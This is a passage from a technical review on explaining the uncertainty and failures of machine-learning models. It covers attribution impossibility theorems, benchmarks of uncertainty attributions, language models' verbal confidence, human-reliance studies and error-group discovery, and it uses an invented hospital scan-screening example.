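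Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information about such flaws than people can see. They also criticised the similarity scores as hard to interpret. In their simulation, a map of pure noise scored 0.965 for highlighting a known signal, close to the 1 that a perfect map scored.

They instead replaced the human viewer with a trained classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 flawed and 100 sound networks on images of simple shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations of 70 networks of each kind, then used it to classify the remaining networks as flawed or sound from single explanations. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

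With integrated gradients, the classifier was 72% to 83% accurate on flat shapes and 99% to 100% accurate on three-dimensional ones. It was at least 98% accurate even on three-dimensional images that lacked the signal and belonged to an unrelated class, although a person could see nothing obvious in the maps for those images.

This is good evidence that the information exists, but the classifier was trained on 70 networks with exactly the flaw in question, and a hospital looking for an unknown flaw has no such collection. The classifier's output also doesn't identify the flaw, so a developer would still have to find out what to repair.

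### What an attribution can prove

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that some common inferences from attributions are unsafe. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output over a baseline set of comparison cases. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, the best-known method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

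Suppose two confidence estimators use only one feature, the sharpness of a scan. Both give a certain scan a score of 0.7, and both average 0.5 over the baseline. Completeness then requires the attribution for sharpness to be 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 in both. But if the scan were slightly sharper, the first estimator's score would rise and the second's would fall. Nobody can tell from the attribution which estimator they have. Linearity extends the example to models with many features, because each feature can have a separate effect of this kind.

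The theorem needs two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the case, and the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The possible models include ones that behave in any of the ways under consideration near the case and follow simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary size satisfy this, but linear models do not.

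Suppose a user wants to know whether a model's output rises or falls with a feature, and decides from the attribution alone. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of not reporting it when it is absent. If both must hold for every possible model, then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin flip achieves 50% for each. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility rules had no effect on relative survival. By the theorem, a zero attribution does not in general justify that conclusion.

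The theorem describes the worst case, and attributions may work better on real networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple model around one case) did much better on some tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image result is less relevant to doctors because it concerns single pixels.

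The proof does not depend on what the output means, so it also covers SHAP or integrated gradients applied to a neural network's confidence score. It doesn't cover the variances that Bley and colleagues use to explain uncertainty, because these don't add up to the output, but that isn't evidence that the variances are faithful.

Changing the feature and running the model again is more dependable. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten pixels where an X-ray might have a watermark, and assume that the output never changes faster than the pixels do. About 20,000 runs would then be enough to test whether changing the pixels by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. A single feature would take five runs by the same formula. To use this method, someone must already suspect particular features.

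*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features carry overlapping information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is complete if it orders every pair of features.

Suppose old scanners produce most of the blurred scans. One training run may give an estimator that relies mainly on blur, and another may give an equally accurate one that relies mainly on the scanner's age. A ranking of the two reasons must then change between runs to be faithful to both estimators. The developer can avoid this by ranking blur and age as tied. A tie is less satisfying than a single cause, but it prevents an expensive decision based on which estimator training happened to produce.

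Another response is to withhold unreliable explanations. In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) propose that when epistemic uncertainty is high, the user should be told only that the model lacks data. For a scan from an unfamiliar machine, a doctor would get this coarse reason instead of a detailed one that might change if the model were retrained. When epistemic uncertainty is low, the user gets a counterfactual if aleatoric uncertainty is high and a feature attribution otherwise.

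### Eight tests of uncertainty attributions

Schiller and colleagues tested uncertainty attributions directly. They trained small networks on a wine-rating dataset with 11 measured features and on the MNIST handwritten digits. They trained and tested each network on five splits of the data, and explained 100 test cases from each split.

To get an ensemble cheaply, they ran the same network many times with random parts switched off. Dropout switches off units, and dropconnect switches off connections between them. They then computed the uncertainty attributions with Bley and colleagues' variance method. The eight tests covered five properties:

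- Correctness. Feature flipping replaces the highest-ranked features with uninformative values and tracks the change in uncertainty.
- Consistency. Two repeatability tests compare attributions of the same case under new random seeds, one by their sizes and one by their order.
- Continuity. Relative input stability measures how much the attribution changes when the input changes slightly and its uncertainty stays about the same.
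- Compactness. Complexity measures how widely the attribution spreads over the features.
- Conveyance. Relative rank improvement checks whether a feature moves up the ranking when the researchers make its value abnormal. Two conveyance similarity tests compare the sizes and order of the attributions with a mathematical approximation of how the uncertainty should spread.

These results are for wine with dropout. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back through the network layer by layer, and input × gradient multiplies each feature's value by its gradient.

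| Test | Better | LRP | Integrated gradients | Input × gradient | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature flipping | Lower | 1.115 | 1.119 | 1.124 | 1.219 | 1.209 |
| Repeatability, sizes | Higher | 0.976 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.964 | 0.947 |
| Repeatability, order | Higher | 0.961 | 0.967 | 0.966 | 0.005 | 0.128 |
| Relative input stability | Lower | 24.1 | 25.9 | 26.2 | 4.5 | 510.4 |
| Complexity | Lower | 1.722 | 1.704 | 1.695 | 2.378 | 2.356 |
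| Relative rank improvement | Higher | 0.715 | 0.719 | 0.719 | −0.498 | −2.012 |
| Conveyance similarity, sizes | Higher | 0.873 | 0.916 | 0.711 | 0.626 | 0.682 |
| Conveyance similarity, order | Higher | 0.875 | 0.899 | 0.689 | 0.041 | 0.156 |

As the researchers expected, these versions of SHAP and LIME, which rely on random sampling, did badly on most tests. Their complexity scores suggest how they failed. SHAP scored 2.378, close to the maximum of 2.398, which would mean equal shares for all 11 features. Its attributions were therefore nearly flat, and their order was close to random on each repeat. SHAP also had the best input stability, perhaps because a flat attribution changes little when the input changes, so a developer who ran only that test would have chosen one of the worst methods.

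Feature flipping, the only test of correctness, showed little difference between the methods. Running SHAP twice produced almost unrelated feature rankings, yet its score on this test was only about 9% worse than LRP's. Replacing features can also produce a case unlike any in the training data, which creates new uncertainty.

Relative rank improvement needs care because its scale is lopsided:

(rank before − rank after) / rank before

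The researchers set each of the 11 features in turn to four standard deviations above its mean and scored the change in its rank. A rise from fifth place to first scores 0.8, while a fall from first to fifth scores −4. The average would be 0.73 if the abnormal feature always ranked first, −2.02 if it always ranked last and −0.65 if the rankings were random. Integrated gradients averaged 0.72, so it ranked the abnormal feature first almost every time. SHAP was close to random, and LIME ranked the abnormal feature last almost every time.

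LIME's result is too regular to be sampling noise, and a user who trusted its ranking would have examined the other features instead of the abnormal measurement. The high scores for integrated gradients and input × gradient may be partly automatic, though, because both methods multiply by a feature's distance from a reference value. An extreme value can therefore get a large attribution even if it isn't the main source of uncertainty.

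The researchers inverted the colours of 25 small patches in each digit image. The average rank improvement was negative for all four methods, from −0.14 for a gradient-based version of SHAP to −0.41 for LRP with dropout. Schiller and colleagues suspect that the test may suit images poorly. Its lopsided scale could contribute, because one fall from first place to third outweighs two rises from hundredth to first. Another test, repeatability of order, could not separate the methods because they all scored a perfect 1.000.

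Dropconnect improved feature flipping on both datasets, including from about 0.75 to 0.50 on the digits. But the researchers applied it only to the last layer and applied dropout to all the fully connected layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropconnect.

They also checked whether different attribution methods scored well on the same cases. On most tests, agreement was below 0.5, where 1 is perfect. For feature flipping, it was 0.82 on wine and 0.04 on the digits. These figures measure agreement in test scores, not in which features the methods identified.

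Low agreement means that a good result for one method doesn't carry over to another. If integrated gradients gives a stable explanation for a patient, LIME's explanation for the same patient may still be unstable. A developer therefore has to test the exact method that doctors will see, on the kind of data they will use. The tests are more useful for choosing a method overall, because the methods' ranking on conveyance similarity of order was much the same from case to case, with a consistency of about 0.85 on both datasets.

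It is also unclear which test to use, because relative rank improvement and conveyance similarity are supposed to measure the same property, yet their scores were almost uncorrelated. Schiller and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the two tests capture different aspects of conveyance, but it could also mean that one of them doesn't measure conveyance well. None of the eight tests checks whether the highlighted features caused the network's wrong answer.

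### When a language model states its own doubts

A language model can express doubt in ordinary words, without any attribution method. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tests whether those words match the model's internal confidence, estimated by sampling more answers to the same question. If only half of these samples give 1961 as a politician's year of birth, "born in 1961" is too decisive, and a faithful answer would be "possibly born in 1961".

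Across ten datasets, 16 models largely failed to match their wording to their confidence. Prompts that told them to reflect on their confidence improved the match by up to 61%. A better match does not make the answers more accurate, since a model's wording can correctly reflect high confidence in a false answer.

In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out long reasoning before they answer. A separate language model scored how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1. The researchers compared these scores with three estimates of internal confidence, based on word probabilities, the model's hidden activations and the consistency of repeated continuations.

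In one comparison, they took an ordinary version of Llama-3.1-8B and a version trained on examples of long reasoning. These are the averages on graduate-level science questions:

| Version | Decisiveness of wording | Confidence from activations | Confidence from word probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.804 | 0.841 | 0.739 |
| Trained on reasoning | 0.463 | 0.888 | 0.787 |

The second version hesitated and corrected itself far more, but both internal estimates rose. Its cautious tone was therefore a poor guide to its internal confidence. The kinds of prompt that had improved the match in ordinary models barely changed it in reasoning models.

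The three estimates of the model's confidence also disagreed about the same text. Across whole reasoning traces, decisive wording had a rank correlation of 0.63 with confidence estimated from word probabilities, but only 0.10 with confidence estimated from repeated continuations. Whether a model's wording counts as faithful therefore depends heavily on which estimate one accepts as its real confidence.

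Both papers tested how much doubt the models expressed, not the reasons they gave for it. If a model says it is unsure because a question is ambiguous, a good match between its wording and its confidence wouldn't show that ambiguity is the reason. A user could test this by rewriting the question to remove the ambiguity. If the model's confidence stays the same, ambiguity was probably not the main reason.

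### Making an explanation predict something

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that every interpretation of a model should undergo tests like this. An interpretation should be falsifiable, reproducible in other runs, and able to predict failures nobody has yet observed.

They give the example of a translation model with a unit that is active whenever the model chooses a masculine word for "doctor". If every doctor in the training data is male and every man is a doctor, the unit could represent "doctor" or "male". Only the first reading implies that the model infers gender from profession. Both readings fit the data perfectly, so telling them apart requires new cases, such as a man who is not a doctor.

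Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against their three standards, and no family meets all three. They judge that sparse autoencoders, which Ma and colleagues used to find concepts behind segmentation failures, are not reproducible. In one case they cite, a feature found in chat data and linked to refusing requests failed to carry over to ordinary web text. The ratings are judgements, not the results of a new experiment, but a developer can turn the standards into tests for an explained confidence estimator.

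The test that takes the least work is to repeat the explanation with new random seeds. The developer should first keep the estimator fixed, to see how much of the explanation is sampling noise. The developer should then retrain the estimator and explain it again. If blur and scanner age swap places in the ranking after retraining, the report should list them as tied.

The developer can also corrupt a known feature, for example by blurring 200 sharp scans that the predictor had read correctly. This test can separate a reason that is true of the estimator from one that is true of the predictor:

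| After blurring | Confidence falls | Confidence stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor makes many new errors | Blur affects both models | The estimator misses a real cause of error |
| The predictor's answers stay right | Blur explains the score but not the errors | Blur explains neither |

The explanation should include blur only when the confidence falls. To check for false alarms, the developer should also add a mark that neither model uses, such as a small tag, and confirm that the explanation leaves it out. Artificial blur may differ from natural blur, so if a result is surprising, the developer should run a second test on naturally blurred scans.

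The developer can randomise the model by shuffling the estimator's record of right and wrong answers, retraining the estimator and explaining it again. If blur still appears in the explanation, the method is probably responding to something in the scans that is unrelated to errors.

The most demanding test is to predict new failures. Suppose all the blurred scans at the first hospital come from one manufacturer's machines, and the predictor is wrong on 30% of them and on 5% of the rest. "Blur" and "manufacturer" explain these errors equally well. A second hospital has newer machines from the same manufacturer that produce sharp images. If blur causes the errors, about 5 of the next 100 answers there should be wrong, and if something else about the manufacturer's images causes them, about 30 should be. The developer writes down both figures before anyone confirms the diagnoses. If 28 answers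 are wrong, blur was not the cause, and buying sharper scanners from that manufacturer would not fix the predictor.

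## Acting on an explanation of failure

An explanation can pass every test of faithfulness and still not help anyone deal with the failure. Suppose the screening hospital confirms that blur causes many of the predictor's errors. A doctor with a blurred scan can order another one if the patient is still in the building. If the patient has a tremor that blurs every scan, the explanation is still correct, but the doctor can do little with it.

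Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that researchers should judge explanations of models by what people can do with them. They call a finding about a model actionable if it guides a decision that someone would not otherwise have made, towards a goal outside interpretability research, such as fewer errors. They rate findings on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely the finding specifies an action, and validation is how good the evidence is that the action works. Some invented findings about the screening model show the difference:

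| Finding | Concreteness | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| Blur contributes to errors | Low | Low |
| Doctors should repeat every scan with sharpness below 0.4 | High | Low |
| In a trial, repeating those scans cut the error rate from 35% to 15% | High | High |

The standard "would not otherwise have made" is hard for an explained confidence score to meet, because a low score alone prompts a doctor to reread the scan. The explanation helps only if it leads her to do something else or to reread the scan more accurately. Orgad and colleagues similarly want researchers, who often compare interpretability methods only with one another, to compare them with other methods too. They cite a benchmark in which ordinary prompting and further training often steered language models better than interpretability methods did.

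The available actions depend on who receives the explanation. A user can override an answer or look for more information, an operator can send the case elsewhere, and a developer can collect data or change the model.

### Tracing doubt to a feature

Wang and colleagues designed their method, egRUE, to give doctors reasons they can act on. The name stands for Expected Gradients Reconstruction Uncertainty Estimate. The method measures uncertainty by how badly a network rebuilds its own input:

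1. The predictor's early layers compress a patient's record into a short list of numbers, and its last layers compute the answer from that list.
2. A decoder, which learns from the same training patients, tries to rebuild the record from the list.
3. For each feature, the method computes the gap between the actual value and the rebuilt one.
4. It multiplies each gap by a weight, which is the feature's share of the total attribution for the answer. The attributions come from expected gradients, a method that averages gradients over many training cases.
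5. The sum of these products is the uncertainty.

As a formula, with xⱼ for the actual value of feature j, x̂ⱼ for the rebuilt value and ωⱼ for the weight:

uncertainty = Σⱼ ωⱼ |xⱼ − x̂ⱼ|

The method assumes that the predictor and the decoder both do badly on patients unlike those in the training data. The weights reflect a further assumption, that a badly rebuilt feature matters only as much as the answer relies on it. Each product is also that feature's contribution to the uncertainty, so the explanation needs no separate method. Here is an invented case:

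| Feature | Gap | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| Diet | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Age | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The uncertainty is 0.50, and most of it comes from smoking. Without the weights, smoking and diet would look equally responsible.

On four medical datasets, egRUE ranked errors at least as well as every alternative that Wang and colleagues tried, with an AUROC between 0.786 and 0.930. On colorectal cancer, it tied with entropy, a much simpler measure.

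The main example is the wrong lung cancer prediction described earlier, for a 71-year-old man who smokes and drinks. Of the total uncertainty of 0.916, "Smoker" contributed 0.48, sex 0.24, alcohol 0.11 and age 0.07. The oncologist responded, "We must know how much he smokes."

This is close to the ideal result, because the explanation led to a question that the patient can answer. But the oncologist had to supply much of the reasoning herself. The figure of 0.48 means that the prediction relied heavily on smoking and that the decoder rebuilt the value badly. The method did not test whether knowing the number of cigarettes would have resolved the problem. The model also accepts only yes or no for smoking, so nobody can enter that number. The doctor can use it in her own judgement straight away, but a developer would have to collect it for thousands of patients and retrain the model.

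The rest of the list is less helpful. Sex made the second-largest contribution, but it doesn't suggest a question to ask. The man's body mass index contributed 0.00, although it was 17.7, below the usual underweight threshold of 18.5, and might well interest a doctor looking for cancer. The figures describe what made the model uncertain, so a doctor shouldn't use them as a list of what to examine in the patient.

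### Five experts and nine questions

Wang and colleagues also tested whether such explanations help people. They asked five medical experts nine questions each about images of blood cells. The model's answer was correct with low uncertainty in a third of the questions, wrong with high uncertainty in another third, and wrong with low uncertainty in the rest. The experts saw the image, the model's answer and the uncertainty score, and rated how much they agreed with the answer. They then saw the explanation and reported whether it had changed their confidence in the answer.

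Before the explanations appeared, the experts agreed with the wrong answers in 12 of 30 responses, despite seeing the uncertainty scores. The explanations tended to raise the experts' confidence in correct answers and lower it in wrong answers with high uncertainty.

The results for the confident errors were mixed. In four responses, the expert's confidence in a wrong answer rose, and each time their reason was that the explanation matched their own sources of doubt. Wang and colleagues present this as a mitigating detail, but it is also a warning that experts can become more willing to accept a wrong answer when they recognise a sensible doubt in the explanation.

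A study this small can show that an effect is possible, but not how large or common it is. The 30 responses are not independent, because they come from five people looking at the same six images. Even if they were, a 95% confidence interval for the rate of agreement with wrong answers would run from about 25% to 58%. The study also had no comparison group. Every expert saw the explanation after the score, so their confidence might have changed just because they looked at the image a second time. The experts also reported their confidence instead of making a new decision, so we don't know how many mistakes the explanations would have prevented.

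### Larger experiments on reliance

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, ran a larger test of confidence displays. They asked 72 participants to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts, such as age and occupation. Participants made their own prediction, received information from a model, and then chose whose prediction to submit. They earned money for correct predictions and lost some for wrong ones. On the 40 cases each participant saw, the model was right 75% of the time and the participants 65%.

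Half of the participants also saw the model's confidence. They used its predictions more often when its confidence was above 80%, while the others relied on the model about equally at every confidence level. Seeing the confidence helped people decide when to trust the model, but their final predictions were no more accurate.

The likely reason is that cases that were hard for the model were also hard for the participants, who were less accurate than the model even when its confidence was low. The screening hospital could have the same problem. The predictor is wrong on 700 of the 2,000 flagged scans. If doctors read those scans instead and were right 90% of the time, there would be 200 errors. If they were right only 60% of the time, there would be 800, which is worse than ignoring the flag. The hospital should measure how well its doctors read flagged scans before paying for explanations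 of the flag.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave nine people a chart of Shapley values for each prediction instead of a confidence score. They relied on the model about as much when its confidence was low as when it was high, and their accuracy did not improve. Nine people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit, and the charts explained each prediction rather than the model's uncertainty about it.

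Other experiments suggest that explaining an answer makes people more willing to accept it without making them better at spotting mistakes. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations encouraged people to accept recommendations but improved performance no more than a confidence display did. In another, explanations led people to accept more correct recommendations but not to reject more incorrect ones. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that AI advice slightly raised people's confidence in their decisions, and that explanations raised it no further.

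Explanations of uncertainty might do better, since they give people reasons to doubt an answer. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) compared them with explanations of the answer. In the study, 208 online workers each judged eight factual claims with help from a language model, which labelled every claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. One group also saw explanations of the label, and another also saw explanations of the certainty, which pointed out where the source documents agreed or conflicted. A control group saw only the label and the certainty. Everyone could open the documents and had to choose between using the model's label and doing more research.

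In all three groups, participants overwhelmingly rated the documents as the most useful source of information, regardless of whether the model was correct or certain. They opened the documents less often when they had an explanation. They also found explanations most helpful when the model was correct or highly certain, although explanations of doubt would be most valuable when it was neither.

In a pilot study by Warren and colleagues, participants had unlimited time to decide whether a claim was true, and they often read the documents and ignored the model and its explanations. The researchers then added a five-minute limit and changed the question to whether to use the model's label. A doctor with a scan in front of her can also examine the evidence herself, so an explanation has to help her read the scan better or faster.

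One way to do that is to point to something she can check. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people who answered quiz questions together with AI systems. Explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching between a person's answer and the AI's by 12%. The paper also cites a 2023 experiment in which showing people where and why an AI might fail improved their reliance on it more than general accounts of its reasoning did. For the screening model, the explanation "this answer depends on the shadow at the upper left, which the blur partly hides" would, if true, be more useful than a bar chart in which blur has the longest bar.

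### Matching the response to the type of failure

An AI system's operator can often act on a confidence score alone. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2024 system that matched GPT-4's performance at up to 98% lower cost by using uncertainty to decide which model should answer each query. Knowing why the model failed becomes useful when different failures need different responses.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on robots in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the mushroom on the plate", and outputs the robot's movements. The researchers trained a small network on the model's activations to predict at every step whether the robot was about to fail. The network also predicts which of ten types of failure is coming,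 such as a failed grasp, the wrong object, the wrong destination or a stuck robot.

To get training data, they used another AI model to label the type and time of each failure in videos of the robots, which cost about one cent per failed attempt. They trained the network only on the moments before a failure so that it would learn to recognise warning signs instead of the aftermath.

The table shows how often the predicted failure type was correct on tasks in the training data and on tasks outside it. The researchers merged the rarest types, which left seven in simulation and five on the real robot. They then averaged accuracy over the types so that common failures would not dominate.

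| Setting | Random guess | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Correct type among top three, unfamiliar tasks | Random guess, top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, new tasks | 14.3% | 34.2% | 25.5% | 59.9% | 42.9% |
| Simulation, new skills | 14.3% | 33.6% | 20.3% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| Real robot | 20.0% | 54.3% | 21.7% | 70.4% | 60.0% |

The network clearly learned something about the types on familiar tasks, but on unfamiliar tasks with the real robot, its first choice was barely better than a guess. Podolinsky and colleagues emphasise that the correct type was often among the top three, and suggest preparing for the riskiest of those three. With only five types, though, three random guesses would include the correct one 60% of the time. The riskiest types would also often be among the three, so following the rule would frequently mean choosing the most cautious response, much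 like responding to an alarm that doesn't identify the type.

The operator also needs the predicted type before the failure happens. In half of the simulation runs, the researchers could certify a threshold that kept false alarms to 20% on familiar tasks and caught at least 35% of failures before they happened. On unfamiliar tasks in those runs, the network gave early warning of 37% of failures on average, and the rest happened before the operator had a type to act on.

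Podolinsky and colleagues demonstrated corrections in a few examples. In one, a simulated robot was about to put a bowl in the wrong compartment of a dish drainer. The system paused the robot and moved its gripper towards the correct side, and the robot then completed the task. The researchers did not measure how often such corrections work. By Orgad and colleagues' standards, the proposed action is concrete but has little validation.

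When one type of failure dominates, even a fairly accurate prediction of the type may not be worth acting on, because treating every case as the dominant type can correct nearly as many errors, or more. Among the screening hospital's flagged scans, blur causes 550 errors and a rare tumour causes 150. Suppose a repeat scan corrects only the errors due to blur, a specialist corrects only those due to the tumour, and each scan can receive only one of these responses. Repeating every flagged scan would correct 550 errors. A system that chose the right response for 80% of each kind of error would correct 560, but at 70% it would correct only 490.

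### Describing groups of failures in words

A developer can use a readable error classifier to look for patterns only if the data have named features. Photographs and scans usually don't, so researchers have built methods that group difficult images and describe each group in words.

*What could go wrong?* (Csurka, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) uses a confidence score to divide images into an easy set, with high confidence, and a hard set, with low confidence. The method then groups similar images within each set. A network that represents images and sentences in a shared space measures how well each sentence in a long prepared list fits each group. To find out what makes a hard group hard, the method compares it with the most similar easy group. One version discards every sentence that fits both. If both groups show streets but only the hard group shows them at night, this version discards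 "a street" and keeps "a photo taken at night".

The method needs no confirmed outcomes, but because it relies on the confidence score, it puts confident errors in the easy set. These make up 250 of the screening predictor's 400 errors on the rare tumour. A sentence describing the tumour might then fit an easy group as well as a hard one, in which case the method would discard the description the developer most needs. Csurka and colleagues allow the developer to sort images by actual performance instead, which avoids the problem once the hospital knows which answers were wrong.

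*PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2023) first has a separate model tag everything it recognises in each image, then searches for combinations of tags on which the predictor's accuracy drops sharply. Removing any tag from a combination must leave a group of images on which accuracy is higher. One image classifier was right on 86.23% of ape photographs, but on only 41.88% of those tagged "black", "hang" and "branch". These descriptions are easy for a developer to understand and, because they consist of tags, easy to check on new images.

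Such a search needs checking because about 100 tags per class, with up to four in a combination, give roughly 4 million combinations, and some may look difficult by chance. Rezaei and colleagues therefore tested their groups on images that the search had not used, and accuracy generally dropped on those images too. The search also can't find a cause that has no tag, which is a serious limit for a tumour that only specialists can name.

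People may still draw the wrong conclusion from a group of failures. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked 15 computer science students to look at groups of everyday photographs on which an object detector did badly. Two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, chose some of the groups, and the others were random collections of errors. For each group, the students described where they thought the detector failed. The researchers then found new photographs matching each description and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that kind of object.

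| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Photographs that matched the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino was significantly better than random errors. Overall, 70 of the 136 descriptions the researchers could check were correct. Three students saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups the algorithms chose.

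A group that looked consistent was no more likely to lead to a correct description. When a student's description matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the algorithms' groups. A consistent group can still lead to a wrong description. Suppose the screening predictor gets 30 of 1,000 scans of patients with pacemakers wrong, and an algorithm that collects similar errors shows the developer 20 of those 30. Every scan shows a pacemaker, so the developer concludes that the predictor does worse on patients with pacemakers. But its error rate for these patients is 3%, compared with 10% overall.

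The developer can avoid this mistake by checking all the scans that fit the description, including those the predictor got right. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should look for examples that contradict a user's hypothesis.

### When more data would help

Developers naturally respond to a group of failures by collecting more examples like them. This makes sense only if the uncertainty is epistemic, so they first need to distinguish it from aleatoric uncertainty.

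*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested how well existing methods separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. One test applied the common entropy formula to 12 methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The rank correlation between the formula's aleatoric and epistemic parts was between 0.78 and 0.99, which suggests that they were not measuring different things. Images with high aleatoric uncertainty nearly always had high epistemic uncertainty too, so a developer would get much the same list of images from either part.

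Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this could account for a correlation of at most 0.45. They reduced the correlation to 0.15 by abandoning the formula and combining two unrelated scores, one measuring how far an image was from familiar ones and the other measuring an ordinary network's uncertainty. The distance score was the best at detecting image damage of the kind and severity it was trained on, but it lost this advantage when the damage was more severe.

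Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) later traced part of the problem to the formula itself. In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, they showed that a finite group of models cannot produce every combination of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. When the models' average confidence is high, the aleatoric part must be larger than the epistemic part.

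Two models can show only a little epistemic uncertainty when their average prediction is confident. Suppose they give a tumour an average probability of 95%. They disagree most if one gives it 100% and the other 90%. The total uncertainty is then 0.29 bits, of which 0.23 is aleatoric and only 0.05 epistemic, after rounding. With 20 models, 19 could give 100% and one 0%. The average would still be 95%, but all 0.29 bits would be epistemic. Christensen and colleagues found that larger groups of models reduce this problem.

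With a small group of models, this bias is worst for confident errors. The formula will attribute most of the uncertainty about a confident answer to noise, even when the models disagree as much as they can. This would discourage a developer from collecting data on these errors, which nobody reviews.

*Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) instead trains separate parts of a network to estimate the two kinds of uncertainty. One part learns to predict the errors that a better model could avoid, and the other learns where the correct label is ambiguous, for example because human annotators disagree. On five benchmarks, this substantially reduced the correlation between the two estimates without making the predictions less accurate. The hospital could use this method only if several doctors had labelled the same scans, so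 that it knew where they disagreed.

Even a perfect separation of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty would depend on the model's inputs. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out that the same variation can count as either, depending on the type of model and the features available. The oncologist's question about smoking is an example. If the data record only whether someone smokes, the difference in risk between light and heavy smokers is noise to the model, and a million more such records would not remove it. If the developer adds the number of cigarettes, the model can learn that difference from more records. "Collect more data" could therefore mean more patients or more facts about each patient, and an uncertainty score alone doesn't show which is needed.

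A learning curve is often a better guide. The developer trains the predictor on a quarter, half and all of the existing data, and measures the error rate for the group in question each time:

| Group | Quarter of the data | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young patients | 30% | 24% | 19% |
| Blurred scans | 36% | 35% | 35% |

In this invented case, more scans of young patients would probably help and more blurred scans would not. The test requires two extra training runs and doesn't depend on any definition of uncertainty. The developer can also check whether an explanation has added anything by comparing scans chosen using the explanation with an equal number chosen by low confidence alone.

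### True reasons that leave nothing to do

Some reasons for a model's uncertainty, such as a patient's age, are things nobody can change. If age accounts for most of the uncertainty, the doctor can order a more reliable test, but a low confidence score alone would have prompted that. The explanation might help a developer, who could look for more training data from patients of that age. A counterfactual explanation has the same problem when the smallest change that would make the model certain is a change of sex or medical history.

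Other reasons point to causes in the predictor's training, which its users cannot change. Bley and colleagues could respond to uncertainty about hats by training their networks on pictures of hats. A hospital that buys a sealed system can only report the problem to the vendor and send the affected cases to doctors in the meantime. Finding such causes may also require tools that examine the training itself, such as influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a model. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2025 study that used influence functions to find harmful examples in a robot's training data. The robot matched or exceeded the best earlier results with 33% of the original data. This is strong validation, but the action came from studying the predictor and its training data rather than from explaining a confidence score.

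A reason can also be a reliable sign of error without being its cause. Suppose the predictor makes more errors on scans taken at night, because most night patients are emergency cases who can't lie still. An estimator that uses the time of the scan would give these scans low scores, and "night" would be a faithful explanation of the scores. The hospital could act on this explanation by having a doctor reread every night scan. But moving emergency patients' scans to the daytime wouldn't reduce the errors, because those patients would still move during the scan.

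## Building a predictor whose reasoning can be read

If the screening predictor often gets night scans wrong, an explained confidence estimator can reveal that night scans are associated with errors, but not whether the predictor uses the time of the scan. The developer of an interpretable predictor can check this, because the explanation is the computation that produced the answer. The main interpretable designs differ in how much of that computation a person can follow.

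### Additive models

An additive model gives each input feature its own term and adds the terms:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + ...

Here b is a fixed baseline and each f is a curve that the developer can plot. In logistic regression every curve is a straight line, while in a generalised additive model the curves can bend. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability, so a score of zero gives 50%.

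The features must be things a person can name, so suppose that a program measures the shadow in each scan. A 34-year-old patient has a tumour, but the model answers "no tumour". With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Term | Patient's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | −1.0 |
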